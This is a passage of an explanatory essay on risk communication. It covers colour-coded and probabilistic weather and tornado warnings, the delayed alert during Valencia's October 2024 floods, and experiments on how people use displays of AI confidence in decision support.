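People may also make the opposite mistake and read colours for impact as signs of likelihood. Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, in *Do Advisories, Warnings, or Color Coding Matter to Risk Perception*, tested weather briefings in which colours from green to purple showed a storm's expected impact. Ten emergency managers read some briefings as plain text and others with the colours added. With colours, they rated the lower-impact storms as less likely to occur, although the text was the same. The sample was very small, and the managers always read the plain versions first, so the order could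 explain part of the effect. In a second experiment, members of the public also gave lower-impact events lower ratings with colours, and many of their ratings of the most serious events were higher.

People may not agree on which colour is worse. Gulacsik cites a 2004 study of the American government's colour code for terrorist threats, in which 58% of participants put the colours in a different order from the official one. People usually rank red as the most dangerous but disagree about yellow and orange. With national colour codes for weather, there may also be no agreement on what to do at each colour.

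### Where forecasters draw the boundary

A real tornado warning is a polygon on a map, and everyone inside it gets the same message. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* (Qin, Joslyn and colleagues, 2024) compared a plain polygon with five formats that added probabilities, two with colour and three with numbers alone. In both experiments, people who saw probabilities understood the risk better and trusted the warning more.

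People given probabilities also made better decisions overall than those given the plain polygon when its boundary was at about a 30% chance of a tornado, but not when it was at 10%. With the 10% boundary, they made more correct decisions about sheltering where the chance was high but fewer where it was low, so overall decision quality was about the same as with the plain polygon.

A likely explanation is that the 10% boundary was closer to the point at which sheltering became worthwhile in the task. Anyone who obeyed the plain warning would then have done well, as user A did with the 20% light in the earlier example. Someone who learned that the chance was only 12% might have stayed put when it was better to shelter. The further a boundary lies from the user's action threshold, the more a probability can improve the user's decisions, so an experiment that tests only one boundary can make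 numbers look either useless or very valuable.

Qin and colleagues also interviewed people who had experienced tornadoes. The interviewees said they would not shelter at a 10% chance of a tornado, but would look for more information and pass it on to others. A signal with only two options, "shelter" and "don't shelter", leaves out this middle response.

A plain polygon causes another error that a probability map might correct. The danger is greatest near the edge of the polygon closest to the tornado, but *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings* (Fields, 2025) describes several studies in which people thought it was greatest at the centre. The people with the least time to act therefore tend to underestimate their risk.

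### False alarms and icy roads

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the cry-wolf effect directly in a 2015 paper, described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). They had 354 students play the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and not salting before a freeze brought a $5,000 penalty, so the action threshold was 20%, the same as user A's. Some students had a computer aid that recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing was above a set level.

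At the standard setting, the aid recommended salting 45 times, and 29 of these (64%) were false alarms. At a more cautious setting, it recommended salting 56 times, with 38 false alarms (68%). Students who experienced the nine extra false alarms followed the advice less often, trusted it less and made worse decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn considered this the first controlled evidence of a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, and called the effect moderate.

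The standard advice was worth following even though nearly two thirds of its recommendations to salt turned out to be unnecessary. Salting on all 45 recommended nights would have cost $45,000 and avoided $80,000 in penalties. If both groups faced the same weather, the cautious setting added 11 nights of salting, at $11,000, and caught two more freezes, avoiding $10,000 in penalties. A manager who followed every recommendation would have ended up only $1,000 worse off than under the standard setting, so almost all the damage from the extra false alarms must have come from how people reacted to them.

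Adding the probability of freezing increased compliance and improved decisions more than reducing the number of false alarms did. This makes sense if people judge a warning by what it led them to expect. A manager who salts because the aid recommends it and then finds the road wet but not frozen may think the aid was wrong. If the aid had also given a 30% chance of freezing, the manager would know that most such nights stay above freezing. Unlike reducing false alarms, stating the probability doesn't require raising the threshold and missing more freezes.

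Advice alone also did poorly in earlier versions of the game. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) reports three experiments in which people made salting decisions for 120 nights. Those who had recommendations did no better than those who saw only a forecast temperature. Uncertainty estimates improved decisions, and adding recommendations to the estimates did not improve them further. Whether that combination helps is unsettled, because Gulacsik and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by LeClerc and Joslyn as evidence that combining numbers with advice can help in simple tasks.

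These results seem to conflict with the experiment on loan officers, who did better with a yes/no signal than with a probability. One difference is that the best threshold for the loans was 50%, so a calibrated recommendation would usually look right afterwards. With a threshold of 20%, good advice to take precautions will often look wrong. People may need a reason to keep following such advice, and a probability gives them one. No experiment has compared the two situations, but if this explanation is right, bare go/no-go signals should work worst where missing a failure is much worse than having to check.

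### False alarms outside the laboratory

Real tornado warnings have false-alarm rates similar to those in the road-ice game. Fields puts the national figure at about 70%. Gulacsik reports that 58% of the 132 warnings around Birmingham, Alabama, between May 2011 and May 2014 were false alarms.

Gulacsik and colleagues summarise the field research on how this affects people. In 2009, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter linked higher false-alarm rates to more casualties from later tornadoes. This fits the cry-wolf effect, and it concerns deaths and injuries rather than points. But it is a correlation, and places with many false alarms may also differ in their housing, the time of day storms arrive or how hard their tornadoes are to see.

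A 2015 study by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues suggests that residents who regard past warnings as wrong may ignore later ones. But research published in 2007 and 2019 indicates that the false-alarm rate people perceive doesn't necessarily match the actual one. If a warning covers only one town and the tornado touches down in the next, the warning officially counts as a false alarm, but a resident may remember it as a narrow escape. If people don't notice the official rate, lowering it may not increase their trust much.

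Warnings also appear to have little effect for reasons other than false alarms. Danielle Nagele and Joseph Trainor studied the tornado seasons from 2008 to 2010 and found that people inside a warned area were no more likely to shelter than people elsewhere in the same county. LeClerc reports that 40% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed at home before Hurricane Ike in 2008, despite warnings of "certain death". A clearer probability would not have helped those who had no transport or nowhere to go.

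More recently, Fields tested the fear of over-warning with 347 participants, who each saw three simulated warnings as either a traditional polygon or a shaded map of probabilities. Participants reported little fatigue with warnings, and those who reported more of it trusted forecasters more. Fields concludes that the data don't support fears of over-warning. This seems too strong, because three simulated warnings are a poor substitute for years of sirens with no tornado, and people who say they aren't tired of warnings may still ignore them.

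The same study gives some reason for caution about showing probabilities. On average, participants who saw the traditional polygon thought a tornado was more likely and would be more severe, and were more willing to protect themselves. Fields suggests that the shaded map raised concern in the places at greatest risk and lowered it farther away. That could be an improvement, since many people in a warned area are in little danger. But Fields measured intentions rather than behaviour, and whether the lower concern was appropriate depends on how much risk a household should accept.

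*Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a rare field experiment that randomized warnings during real and potentially threatening weather. Warnings that described likely impacts changed behaviour no more than warnings that described only the weather. People responded more when the event was closer in time. The experiment did not test probabilities, but it suggests that better wording can matter less than how soon the danger will arrive.

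### Points, lives and people who struggle with numbers

In the tornado game, being caught without shelter was about five times as bad as sheltering at the first update. For a family with a basement, being caught upstairs by a real tornado is far more than five times as bad as spending half an hour downstairs. If it were 1,000 times as bad, the family's action threshold would be a 0.1% chance of a tornado. Everyone in a warned area might then be above the threshold, and giving them a percentage could only lead some of them not to shelter. The interviewees who would stay upstairs at a 10% chance were probably making a mistake if they had a safe place close by.

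Other users have much higher thresholds. A hospital may put some patients at risk by moving them away from windows, and a factory may have to stop a production line. As with users A and B, no single warning suits both these users and the family. The laboratory results apply best to people whose trade-offs resemble those in the games.

A household's own chance of being hit is also much lower than the false-alarm figures might suggest. A warning counts as correct if a tornado appears anywhere in the warned area, even though most homes there will escape. Accurate percentages for individual homes could therefore be very small. LeClerc notes that people sometimes treat probabilities near zero as no risk, and that people who have lived through repeated events tend to judge rare ones less likely than do people who have only read the odds. The tornado game tested chances up to 40%, so it provides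 little evidence of how people would respond to 1%.

The participants were also young, with an average age of 19, and most lived in Washington State, where tornadoes are rare. As university students, they may be better with percentages than the general public. But Gulacsik cites a 2018 study by Margaret Grounds and Joslyn in which people at every level of education made better weather decisions with probabilities. A small group with very low numeracy may not have benefited, but their decisions were no worse with probabilities than with a conventional forecast. It isn't known whether these findings hold when forecasts change every few minutes, as they did in the tornado game.

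There is good evidence that most people can use a percentage and that colours or unexplained categories can mislead them, but much less evidence that percentages would save lives.

### Firms and the weather service's plans

Businesses may gain more from probabilities than households do, because they lose sales and working time when they close for a warning. Klockow-McClain, Boehmer and colleagues (2021), in *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather*, asked nearly 500 firms in and around Dallas and Fort Worth how they would respond to current warnings and to probabilistic ones. They estimated from the answers that a probabilistic system would avoid $2.3 billion to $7.6 billion in costs a year. The United States has just over 2,000 tornado warnings a year, so that is roughly $1 million to $4 million per warning.

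The estimate depends on what firms said they would do, and managers may act differently with a storm approaching. The estimated saving is from reduced disruption, mainly because firms would stay open when the chance of a tornado seemed low. Their employees and customers would bear much of the risk if a tornado then arrived. A firm's threshold for closing may be higher than that of the people on its shop floor, and giving the firm a probability doesn't settle whose threshold should apply.

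The National Weather Service has worked towards more detailed warnings for years. Smith (2026), in *National Weather Service plans to launch severe weather warning system late 2027*, reports that the first stage, called Threats-in-Motion, will update thunderstorm and tornado warnings continuously as storms move. This should give people farther along a storm's path more consistent notice, but continuous updates alone don't tell them how likely the storm is to hit them.

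For now, the National Weather Service still uses the old categories. It had planned to drop the "advisory", its label for less serious hazards, by 2024, according to Gulacsik and colleagues' work on briefings. But its *Public Information Statement 26-62* (September 2026) proposes a new technical format for sending out watches, warnings and advisories.

The experiments suggest that presentation will matter a great deal if probabilities reach the public. The tornado game used several colours because the service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, had built such a scale into its prototype tools. That scale produced the largest overestimates at high risk and the most confusion between probability and severity when it appeared without numbers. Printing the range of percentages beside each colour would correct some of these errors, and printing the range alone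 would correct more.

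## The red warning in Valencia in October 2024: a colour without an agreed action

In the tornado and road-ice experiments, the volunteers knew which choices they had and what each would cost. Officials who receive a national weather warning usually have to work out both for themselves. On 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency, AEMET, issued a red warning, its highest level, for part of Valencia province at 07:36. The regional government sent an alert to people's phones at 20:11, when many towns were already under water. The Leader's *Two Years of Grief* (2026) puts the toll at 233 dead and two missing.

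### Two ways to choose a colour

AEMET sets the colour of a rain warning by how much rain it expects in one hour or in twelve. Its *Informe sobre el episodio meteorológico de precipitaciones torrenciales y persistentes* (2024) lists the warnings for that day. Those for Valencia province gave these amounts.

| Colour | Rain in one hour | Rain in twelve hours |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 20–30 mm | 60–80 mm |
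| Orange | 40–60 mm | 100–140 mm |
| Red | 90 mm | 180–200 mm |

The thresholds vary by area. In the mountains of Albacete, further inland, 30 mm in an hour was enough for orange. Anyone with a rain gauge can check afterwards whether the colour was right, but rainfall amounts don't show what the water will do once it reaches the ground.

The UK Met Office tries to include those effects. *Decision Making With Risk-Based Weather Warnings*, by Mu, Kaplan and Dankers, describes the matrix it has used since 2011, with four levels of likelihood on one axis and four of impact on the other. Forecasters estimate the likelihood from computer models and the impact from their knowledge of the area, then tick one of the 16 cells, each of which has a colour. The public mainly hears the colour, while the tick is chiefly for emergency managers, although anyone can look it up.

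Very different situations can share a colour. Mu and colleagues built an experiment around the matrix, in which students could pay 500 tokens to move goods into a warehouse before a storm. The likelihood levels meant chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the damage rose with the impact level. Yellow covers both a storm of the highest likelihood and second-lowest impact and one of the lowest likelihood and highest impact. Under one set of the experiment's damage figures, the first storm has an 80% chance of costing 1,000 tokens, an expected loss of 800, so the student should move the goods. The second has a 20% chance of costing 1,800, an expected loss of 360, so the student should leave them.

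The same thing happens with amber. With lower damage figures, one amber storm has an 80% chance of costing 900 tokens and another has a 40% chance of costing 1,200. The expected losses are 720 and 480, so only the first justifies spending 500. Outside the laboratory, the two warnings may also call for different preparations, such as gritting the roads when snow will almost certainly slow the morning traffic, or testing the hospital's generator when a storm will probably miss a town but could cut it off.

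The 341 students in the experiment did better when they could see the tick. With it, their decisions were worth an average of 1,541 tokens a round, compared with 1,520 for students who saw only the colour. Perfect choices would have been worth 1,561, so the tick closed about half the gap, though this was worth only about five pence per student at the experiment's exchange rate. Showing the coloured matrix without the tick didn't help. Students chose best on red, where moving the goods was always right, and worst on yellow.

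### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Companies and government agencies use similar matrices for many other risks. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Most of the other pairs fall into the same category or into categories whose ranges overlap. He also showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

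In the warehouse experiment, the lower colour can mark the larger risk. With a third set of damage figures, an 80% chance of losing 975 tokens (an expected loss of 780) is yellow, while a 60% chance of losing 1,075 (an expected loss of 645) is amber. In weather, severe events often tend to be the unlikely ones. Cox found that such errors are worst under this pattern, and that following the matrix can then be worse than choosing at random.

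People who use matrices usually reply that they need them to start a discussion and set rough priorities, and that they rarely have the numbers for a proper calculation. A weather service might also want to rank a possible disaster above a near-certain nuisance, even if the nuisance has the larger expected loss. These arguments are reasonable as long as decision-makers can see which cell the forecaster ticked, but weaker if they hear only "amber".

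Spain's red has a related weakness, because it is AEMET's highest colour and has no upper limit. The weather station at Turís, inland from Valencia city, recorded 720 mm of rain in twelve hours on 29 October, four times the amount in that morning's red warnings.

### 29 October, hour by hour

A pocket of cold air high in the atmosphere, cut off from the main airflow, caused the rain. Spanish forecasters call this a dana. Much of the water ran into the Poyo ravine, a usually dry channel that passes through the towns south of Valencia city.

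The timeline below draws on AEMET's report, the Spanish environment ministry's log (MITECO, 2024) and the river authority's provisional measurements in *Episodio de lluvias y avenidas* (CHJ, 2025). Some times come from the testimony of José Ángel Núñez, head of climatology at AEMET's Valencian office, to a parliamentary inquiry (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). The time when the phone alert came up is from Ara's *The technician who validated the DANA alert*.

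| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 07:36 | Red warning for the southern coast of the province | AEMET |
| 09:41 | Red warning for the northern coast and northern interior, until 18:00 | AEMET |
| 12:07 | River authority reports 264 m³ of water per second in the Poyo ravine, rising | MITECO |
| 16:13 | River authority reports 28.7 m³ per second, falling | MITECO |
| 17:00 | Regional emergency committee starts its meeting | Congreso de los Diputados |
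| 17:10 | First deaths, beside a ravine with no flow gauge | Congreso de los Diputados |
| 18:00–19:00 | Committee suspends its meeting | Congreso de los Diputados |
| 18:36 | Technician first hears about sending a phone alert | Ara |
| 18:43 | River authority reports 1,686 m³ per second, rising | MITECO |
| 18:55 | Flow reaches 2,283 m³ per second and the flood disables the gauge | CHJ |
| 20:11 | Regional government sends the phone alert | Congreso de los Diputados |

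The times of the first red warning and the phone alert are well established. The ministry's log is one side's account in a dispute in which the national and regional governments blame each other. Núñez was defending his own agency, although he was legally obliged to tell the truth.

According to Safe Communities Portugal, most of the victims disappeared between 19:00 and 20:00, many of them in garages and on flooded floors of buildings. The mayor of Catarroja, a town near the ravine, told the investigating judge that the emergency services never called her and that the alert arrived while people were rescuing their neighbours (Marco, 2026, *La alcaldesa de Catarroja relata a la jueza de la dana*).

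The regional alert was also poorly written. It didn't tell residents to go to upper floors, according to Marco (2026), in *Una alcaldesa del PP presume ante la jueza de haber alertado*. The mayor of Carlet, another town in the province, had given that advice an hour and a half earlier.

### Who could send the alert

AEMET can issue a colour-coded warning but has no power to send a phone alert. The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, ruled that civil protection was the regional government's responsibility, as reported in Ara's *A judge rejects a complaint against the Spanish government delegate*. Núñez testified that Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge of emergencies, was clearly directing the response at the committee's meeting.

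So someone was in charge, but the red warning did not automatically lead to a meeting or an alert. Núñez said that since 2003 Valencian governments had usually called officials together before the rain started, even when the formal conditions for convening the committee had not been met. Nobody did so in 2024. The judge thought the forecasts should have led to a meeting that morning, according to The Olive Press (2025). The custom apparently depended on whoever was in office choosing to follow it.

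When the committee met, it still had to settle questions that officials could have answered months earlier. Núñez recalled a discussion about which parts of the province should get the alert and whether to tell people to stay indoors. He asked what sense it made to divide up the province when half of it was flooded. The committee also worried that the Forata dam might fail. The meeting stopped for an hour at 18:00, and Núñez said nobody had yet explained why.

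Pradas's call log, described in Ara's *The DANA judge*, shows that she could not reach the regional president, Carlos Mazón, between 18:30 and 19:43, while officials were discussing the alert. It doesn't show whether she was waiting for his approval. In October 2026, the judge found clear signs that Pradas and her emergencies chief, Emilio Argüeso, could have prevented the deaths in La Torre, a district on the edge of Valencia city. RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) reports that the judge cited both the wording of the alert and the two officials' ignorance of their own powers.

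These are an investigating judge's findings, and nobody has yet stood trial on them. The judge recommended trying Mazón, who resigned in November 2025, and called his long lunch on the day of the floods "a decisive factor in the deadly human toll" (TerraDaily). In March 2026 a higher court refused because it saw no evidence that he had broken the law (Black Belt News Network). *Dos años de la DANA* (Rodríguez Corchado, 2026) reports that the courts were still investigating why the alert came so late at the second anniversary of the floods.

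Whatever the courts decide, the red warning left officials to work out when to send an alert, to whom, and with what advice. By contrast, a nurse who records a NEWS2 score of 7 already knows who has to come and how urgently. Under the cost-loss rule, the action threshold for a phone message should be very low, because staying off the roads and out of garages for an evening is a small inconvenience compared with the lives the message might save.

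If every red warning triggered a phone alert, people might start to ignore the alerts, since many red warnings presumably pass without deaths. A more modest rule could require the committee to meet within an hour of a red warning and authorise one named official to send a message drafted in advance. The committee could still judge which area to alert and when, without having to work out who decides.

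The US Department of Homeland Security's colour code for terrorist threats, in use until 2011, had a more basic problem, since most people in the 2004 study put its colours in the wrong order. According to Gulacsik, the government introduced the scale without testing whether the public could understand it. Such a test would have revealed this problem but not the one in Valencia, where nothing suggests that officials were unsure whether red was worse than orange.

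### Were the forecast and the river data good enough?

Mazón's party has blamed the delay on an "information blackout" by AEMET and the river authority. If officials lacked the information they needed, a better rule for responding to a red warning would have made little difference.

AEMET underestimated the rain. In its special bulletin that morning, it said totals could locally exceed 150–180 mm in 12 to 24 hours, but Turís got 772 mm over the day. Núñez pointed out that the red level begins at 180 mm, both in the warning and in the region's own flood plan, and accused Mazón of treating that figure as a maximum. Núñez is right about the definition, but an official could easily take the only number in a warning as the amount to prepare for. Núñez also told the inquiry that red warnings are not all alike and that meteorologists normally explain the likely impacts at meetings beforehand. There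 was no meeting that morning, so officials had less chance to hear how bad this one might be.

The timing of the warnings may also have misled people. Until late afternoon, the red warnings were due to end at 18:00, and around midday Mazón said publicly that the storm would move away at about that time. AEMET then extended the red warning on the northern coast but let it drop to orange at 18:00 in the northern interior and on the southern coast. Núñez estimated that water from the hills takes an hour and a half to two hours to reach the coastal lagoon, so a rain warning can end before the flood arrives. The colour described the rain, but Núñez said that by the time the committee met, the problem had shifted from the weather to the rivers.

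The river data had a more serious gap. The ministry's log contains no email about the flow in the Poyo ravine between 16:13, when it was low and falling, and 18:43, when it was almost 60 times as high. Anyone relying on the 16:13 message would have thought the danger there was passing. The judge asked the river authority for its data from that period and an account of how it passed them on, according to Crónica Económica.

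But the authority was still sending information about the rain. The log lists seven automatic alerts for the Poyo gauge and the nearby town of Chiva between 16:26 and 18:28, with up to 75 mm of rain in an hour. The national minister then responsible for the environment counted 198 communications from the river authority that day, so the important ones may have been easy to miss.

An immediate report from the flow gauge would probably not have gained much time. Núñez testified that the first flood came down other ravines, which had no gauges, and that a footbridge in Picanya collapsed at 18:17, as the water at the Poyo gauge began to rise. If so, an immediate report would have reached officials less than half an hour before the actual one. After receiving the actual report, they took another 88 minutes to send the alert. According to the technician's testimony in Ara, regional staff received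 a warning that the Poyo was overflowing but did not pass it on to the committee.

Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas* reports that the judge and Valencia's Provincial Court both rejected the claim of a blackout. The judge held that AEMET's warnings covered the various areas and came early enough. In an earlier ruling, quoted by La Marea (2025), she wrote that the material damage could not have been avoided but the deaths could. That is probably too strong if it means every death, because some people died soon after 17:00 beside a ravine that nobody was measuring. An alert at midday might have kept them at home, but one sent as soon as the Poyo gauge rose would have been too late.

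Other people acted on public information alone. The University of Valencia cancelled classes, and the mayor of Carlet sent residents upstairs at about 18:40. Better data might have led officials to send a stronger message or warn a smaller area, but the lack of it doesn't explain why they sent no warning to phones all day.

The region responded differently the next year. On 28 September 2025, it sent a phone alert at 15:28, shortly after AEMET issued a red warning and before the storm arrived, according to Ara's *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment* (2025). Officials may have acted early more because they remembered the previous October than because of any new rule.

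## Experiments on how people use displays of AI confidence

A traffic light can show an AI's confidence in each answer, so that users know which ones to check. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared such a light with decimal numbers in an online experiment with 104 people.

### Eight replies to a customer's email

Participants played a customer service worker at a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, an AI ranked eight ready-made replies by how likely they were to fit, and the participant picked one. The researchers randomly assigned 51 people to see a coloured light for each reply and 53 to see a decimal score. Everyone learned that the AI's first choice was right 80% of the time. In two of the emails, the correct reply was ranked second, and a yellow light or a score below 0.80 next to the first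 reply served as the warning.

The colour group chose correctly 91% of the time and the number group 92%, so neither format did clearly better overall. But the groups differed on three emails, and the paper gives the AI's scores for two of them.

| Email | AI's two highest scores | Colours | Correct with colours | Correct with decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 43 of 51 (84%) | 51 of 53 (96%) |
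| Ninth | 0.57 and 0.43 | Both yellow | 45 of 51 (88%) | 35 of 53 (66%) |

A boundary between yellow and red set between 0.24 and 0.43 could have produced both results, provided that the second reply was correct each time. In the sixth email, the correct reply would then have been red, which people could easily read as "wrong", although 0.24 is about twice the chance of picking the correct reply at random from eight. In the ninth, the decimals favoured the wrong reply by 0.57 to 0.43. The colour group could still see which reply the AI ranked first, but with both lights yellow they could not see the size of its lead, so they had more reason to read the email closely and decide for themselves.

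Hiding the difference in scores helped only because the higher-scoring reply was wrong. If the AI's scores are calibrated, a reply scored 0.57 is right more often than one scored 0.43, so showing both as yellow would do harm whenever it led people to pick the lower-scoring reply without a good reason.

The paper is inconsistent about which emails had a wrong first recommendation. It names the fourth and ninth, but its explanation of the results treats them as the sixth and ninth and calls the difference on the fourth, where the number group also did better, a puzzle. The sixth and ninth seem more likely, because a red light beside a wrong reply should have helped the colour group.

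A more serious weakness is that each email always came with the same scores and in the same position. Both groups read the same emails, so the emails' difficulty alone can't explain the gap between the groups, but it might explain why the gap changed direction. Another is that the researchers ran nine tests, and none of the three differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. The experiment shows how a colour boundary can help or hurt, but it is weak evidence of how often either happens.

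The traffic light didn't make the work easier either. Participants rated their task load at 32 out of 100 with colours and 27 with decimals, a difference that could be due to chance. Markus and colleagues suggest that when two replies have the same colour, users have to make the choice themselves, which takes effort. The study had no group without a signal, so it is unclear whether either format was better than the ranking alone.

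### Confidence scores and joint accuracy

A correct answer does not by itself show that a person relied on the AI appropriately, because they may have ignored it and been right anyway. Researchers therefore often ask people to answer alone first and then show them the AI's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only the cases where the two answers differ. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switch to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that they reject. A display that makes people follow the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong, will lower under-reliance and raise over-reliance, so a study needs to report both.

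Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that displaying an AI's confidence can change when people trust it without making their decisions more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that people in the study accepted the AI's recommendations more often when its displayed confidence was high than when it was low. But they also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence, so their own judgment was no better an alternative.

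Suppose an AI handles 100 cases. It is right on 95% of the 60 easy ones and 55% of the 40 hard ones, and it marks the hard ones as uncertain. Alone, it gets 79 right. If a user takes over the 40 marked cases and is also right on 55% of them, the total is still 79, even though the user relied on the AI only where it is most accurate. If the user is right on 75% of them, the total rises to 87.

The same user would do worse with a more accurate AI whose confidence was uninformative. If the AI were right on 82% of cases but showed the same confidence for all of them, the user, who is right on 75%, would have no reason to override it, and together they would be right on 82%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) proves with a mathematical model that a less accurate AI can be more useful to a person if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The model assumes that people know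 exactly how likely they are to be right, which real users don't.

Some later experiments found the improvement that Zhang, Liao and Bellamy did not. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence led people to follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Marusich and colleagues also found an improvement when they showed people pre-checked uncertainty estimates. They then tested different displays on 600 people, varying whether they saw a needle or a plot of dots, and a single estimate or a whole distribution. The format made no meaningful difference. This suggests that the quality of the scores matters more than how they are displayed, though none of the displays was a traffic light.

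In *Combining Uncertainty Information With AI Recommendations Supports Calibration With Domain Knowledge*, Subramanian et al. (2023) had people identify plants and animals. AI recommendations raised their accuracy and confidence. Also showing them the AI's probabilities raised accuracy further but not confidence, so the probabilities may help counter the overconfidence that AI advice can cause.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer, but explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question raised appropriate switching by 12%. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedged wording made people more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike, so they accepted fewer of an AI's answers without becoming more accurate.

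People can also know how good an AI is and still make little use of it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They were right 49.8% of the time when they could see its answers, so most would have done much better by copying it. Explanations didn't help. Each extra point of confidence in their own first answer lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation by about 42%.

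Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

### Two alarm levels or four

The two-level alarm is the simplest output-level display. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared it with a four-level alarm in a simulated subway baggage check. Students used X-ray images to decide whether each bag was dangerous, after an AI had given its assessment. A forbidden item, such as a knife, appeared in 30% of the images. The two-level alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe", and the four-level alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images where the AI was less sure.

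Different groups worked with an AI that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The two extra messages added detail, as the design for the 90% version shows.

| Alarm and message | Images out of 100 | With a forbidden item | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level: Danger | 34 | 27 | 79% |
| Two-level: Safe | 66 | 3 | 5% |
| Four-level: Danger | 27 | 24 | 89% |
| Four-level: Warning | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Four-level: Possible safe | 9 | 2 | 22% |
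| Four-level: Safe | 57 | 1 | 2% |

The two-level alarm only merges the four messages into pairs, so by Blackwell's theorem a perfect reasoner could never do worse with four levels. But Zhou's participants did worse with four levels when the AI was 90% accurate. Zhou measured performance by d′, which is zero for guessing and rises with the ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones. The 90% accurate AI scored 2.56 on its own. People using it scored about 2.8 with the two-level alarm but only 1.87 with the four-level alarm, which was worse than the AI alone. At 70% and 80% accuracy, the two alarms gave similar results.

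The two intermediate messages can't easily explain such a large drop. Someone who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" and guessed at random on the other 16 images would have scored about 2.4. To reach 1.87, participants must have rejected some of the AI's confident messages or done worse than chance on those 16 images. Perhaps seeing the AI express doubt made them trust it less in general.

The result could also be due to chance, because each accuracy level had only six participants. The same six people used both alarms, which makes the comparison stronger than one between separate groups, but one or two unusual people could still produce the result. Zhou also excluded a participant who did worse than the AI, on the grounds that he had misunderstood the task or ignored the instructions, and a single exclusion can matter in groups this small.

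Participants who worked with the 70% AI said they wanted more information from it, even if this slowed them down. Those with the 90% AI were increasingly willing to let it clear safe bags on its own. Graded alarms plausibly help people more when an AI often errs, but the performance data don't establish this.

### More detail, and labels on top of numbers

Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students an AI's diagnoses with no uncertainty information, a moderate amount or a high amount. Both amounts gave participants a more accurate idea of what the AI could do and improved cognitive load, the mental effort the task demanded. These two changes partly explained the effect of uncertainty information on appropriate reliance.

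Jaki and colleagues conclude that moderate detail about uncertainty works best. Their evidence for preferring it to high detail looks weak. They emphasise that high detail did not make the AI seem more transparent, but perceived transparency had no significant role in whether people relied on the AI appropriately. They also randomized only the amount of detail, so their explanation of why it helped relies on a statistical model of correlations between measurements, and people who understood the AI better may have differed in other ways. Still, the study is one of the few with clinical participants, and it suggests that some uncertainty information is better than none.

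Another option is to keep the number and add a simple reliability label. Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, tested this in three experiments with more than 900 people. Participants played an electricity grid operator in an area with high fire danger. They saw a wind speed forecast, drawn as a line with a range around it, and decided whether to cut the power in case the wind exceeded 50 miles an hour. Many forecasts also had a label of "low", "medium" or "high" forecaster confidence. The labels described the confidence of human forecasters, but developers could attach similar labels to an AI's estimates.

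A correct decision earned five cents, cutting the power cost two, and leaving it on in a dangerous wind cost ten. Cutting the power therefore paid better on average when the chance of dangerous wind was above 35%. When the forecast gave a 25% chance, a "low" label made people more likely to cut the power. When the chance was 50% or 75%, the same label made them less likely to. Both changes moved people away from the better-paid choice. A "high" label had little effect in most cases.

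No single discount explains both changes, although it can be reasonable to discount a forecast that experts doubt. The label would have to raise one estimate above 35% and lower the others below it. Different people may have discounted in different directions, or the label may just have made them less decisive, as Fygenson and colleagues interpret the result. In earlier research by Padilla and colleagues, less confident forecasters made volunteers more cautious. The newer experiments suggest that this effect depends on whether the forecast is above or below the action threshold.

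Some participants saw the confidence level as red, yellow or green. The colours changed their decisions in much the same way as words did, but participants thought the colours suited danger better than uncertainty. This could cause confusion on a screen that shows both a risk and the AI's confidence in it. For example, a red light beside a low but doubtful risk score could lead a hurried nurse to think the patient is in danger. The "medium" label added little, since its effect was not consistently different from that of "high".

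Studies that measure only trust can't show whether a display works. *Trusting AI* (2025) showed 147 people scenes from Pac-Man, Minesweeper and a penalty shoot-out, first with a yes/no prediction and then with a graded one. A third of them changed their move in more than half of the scenes. Trust in the AI rose for 48% and fell for 52%. The paper highlights the 43 participants who had a negative attitude to AI, 58% of whom came to trust it more. But the study did not measure whether the new moves were better, so the changes in trust are not evidence of appropriate reliance. The graded prediction also always came second, so some of the changes may be due to seeing the scene twice.

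### When the confidence is wrong

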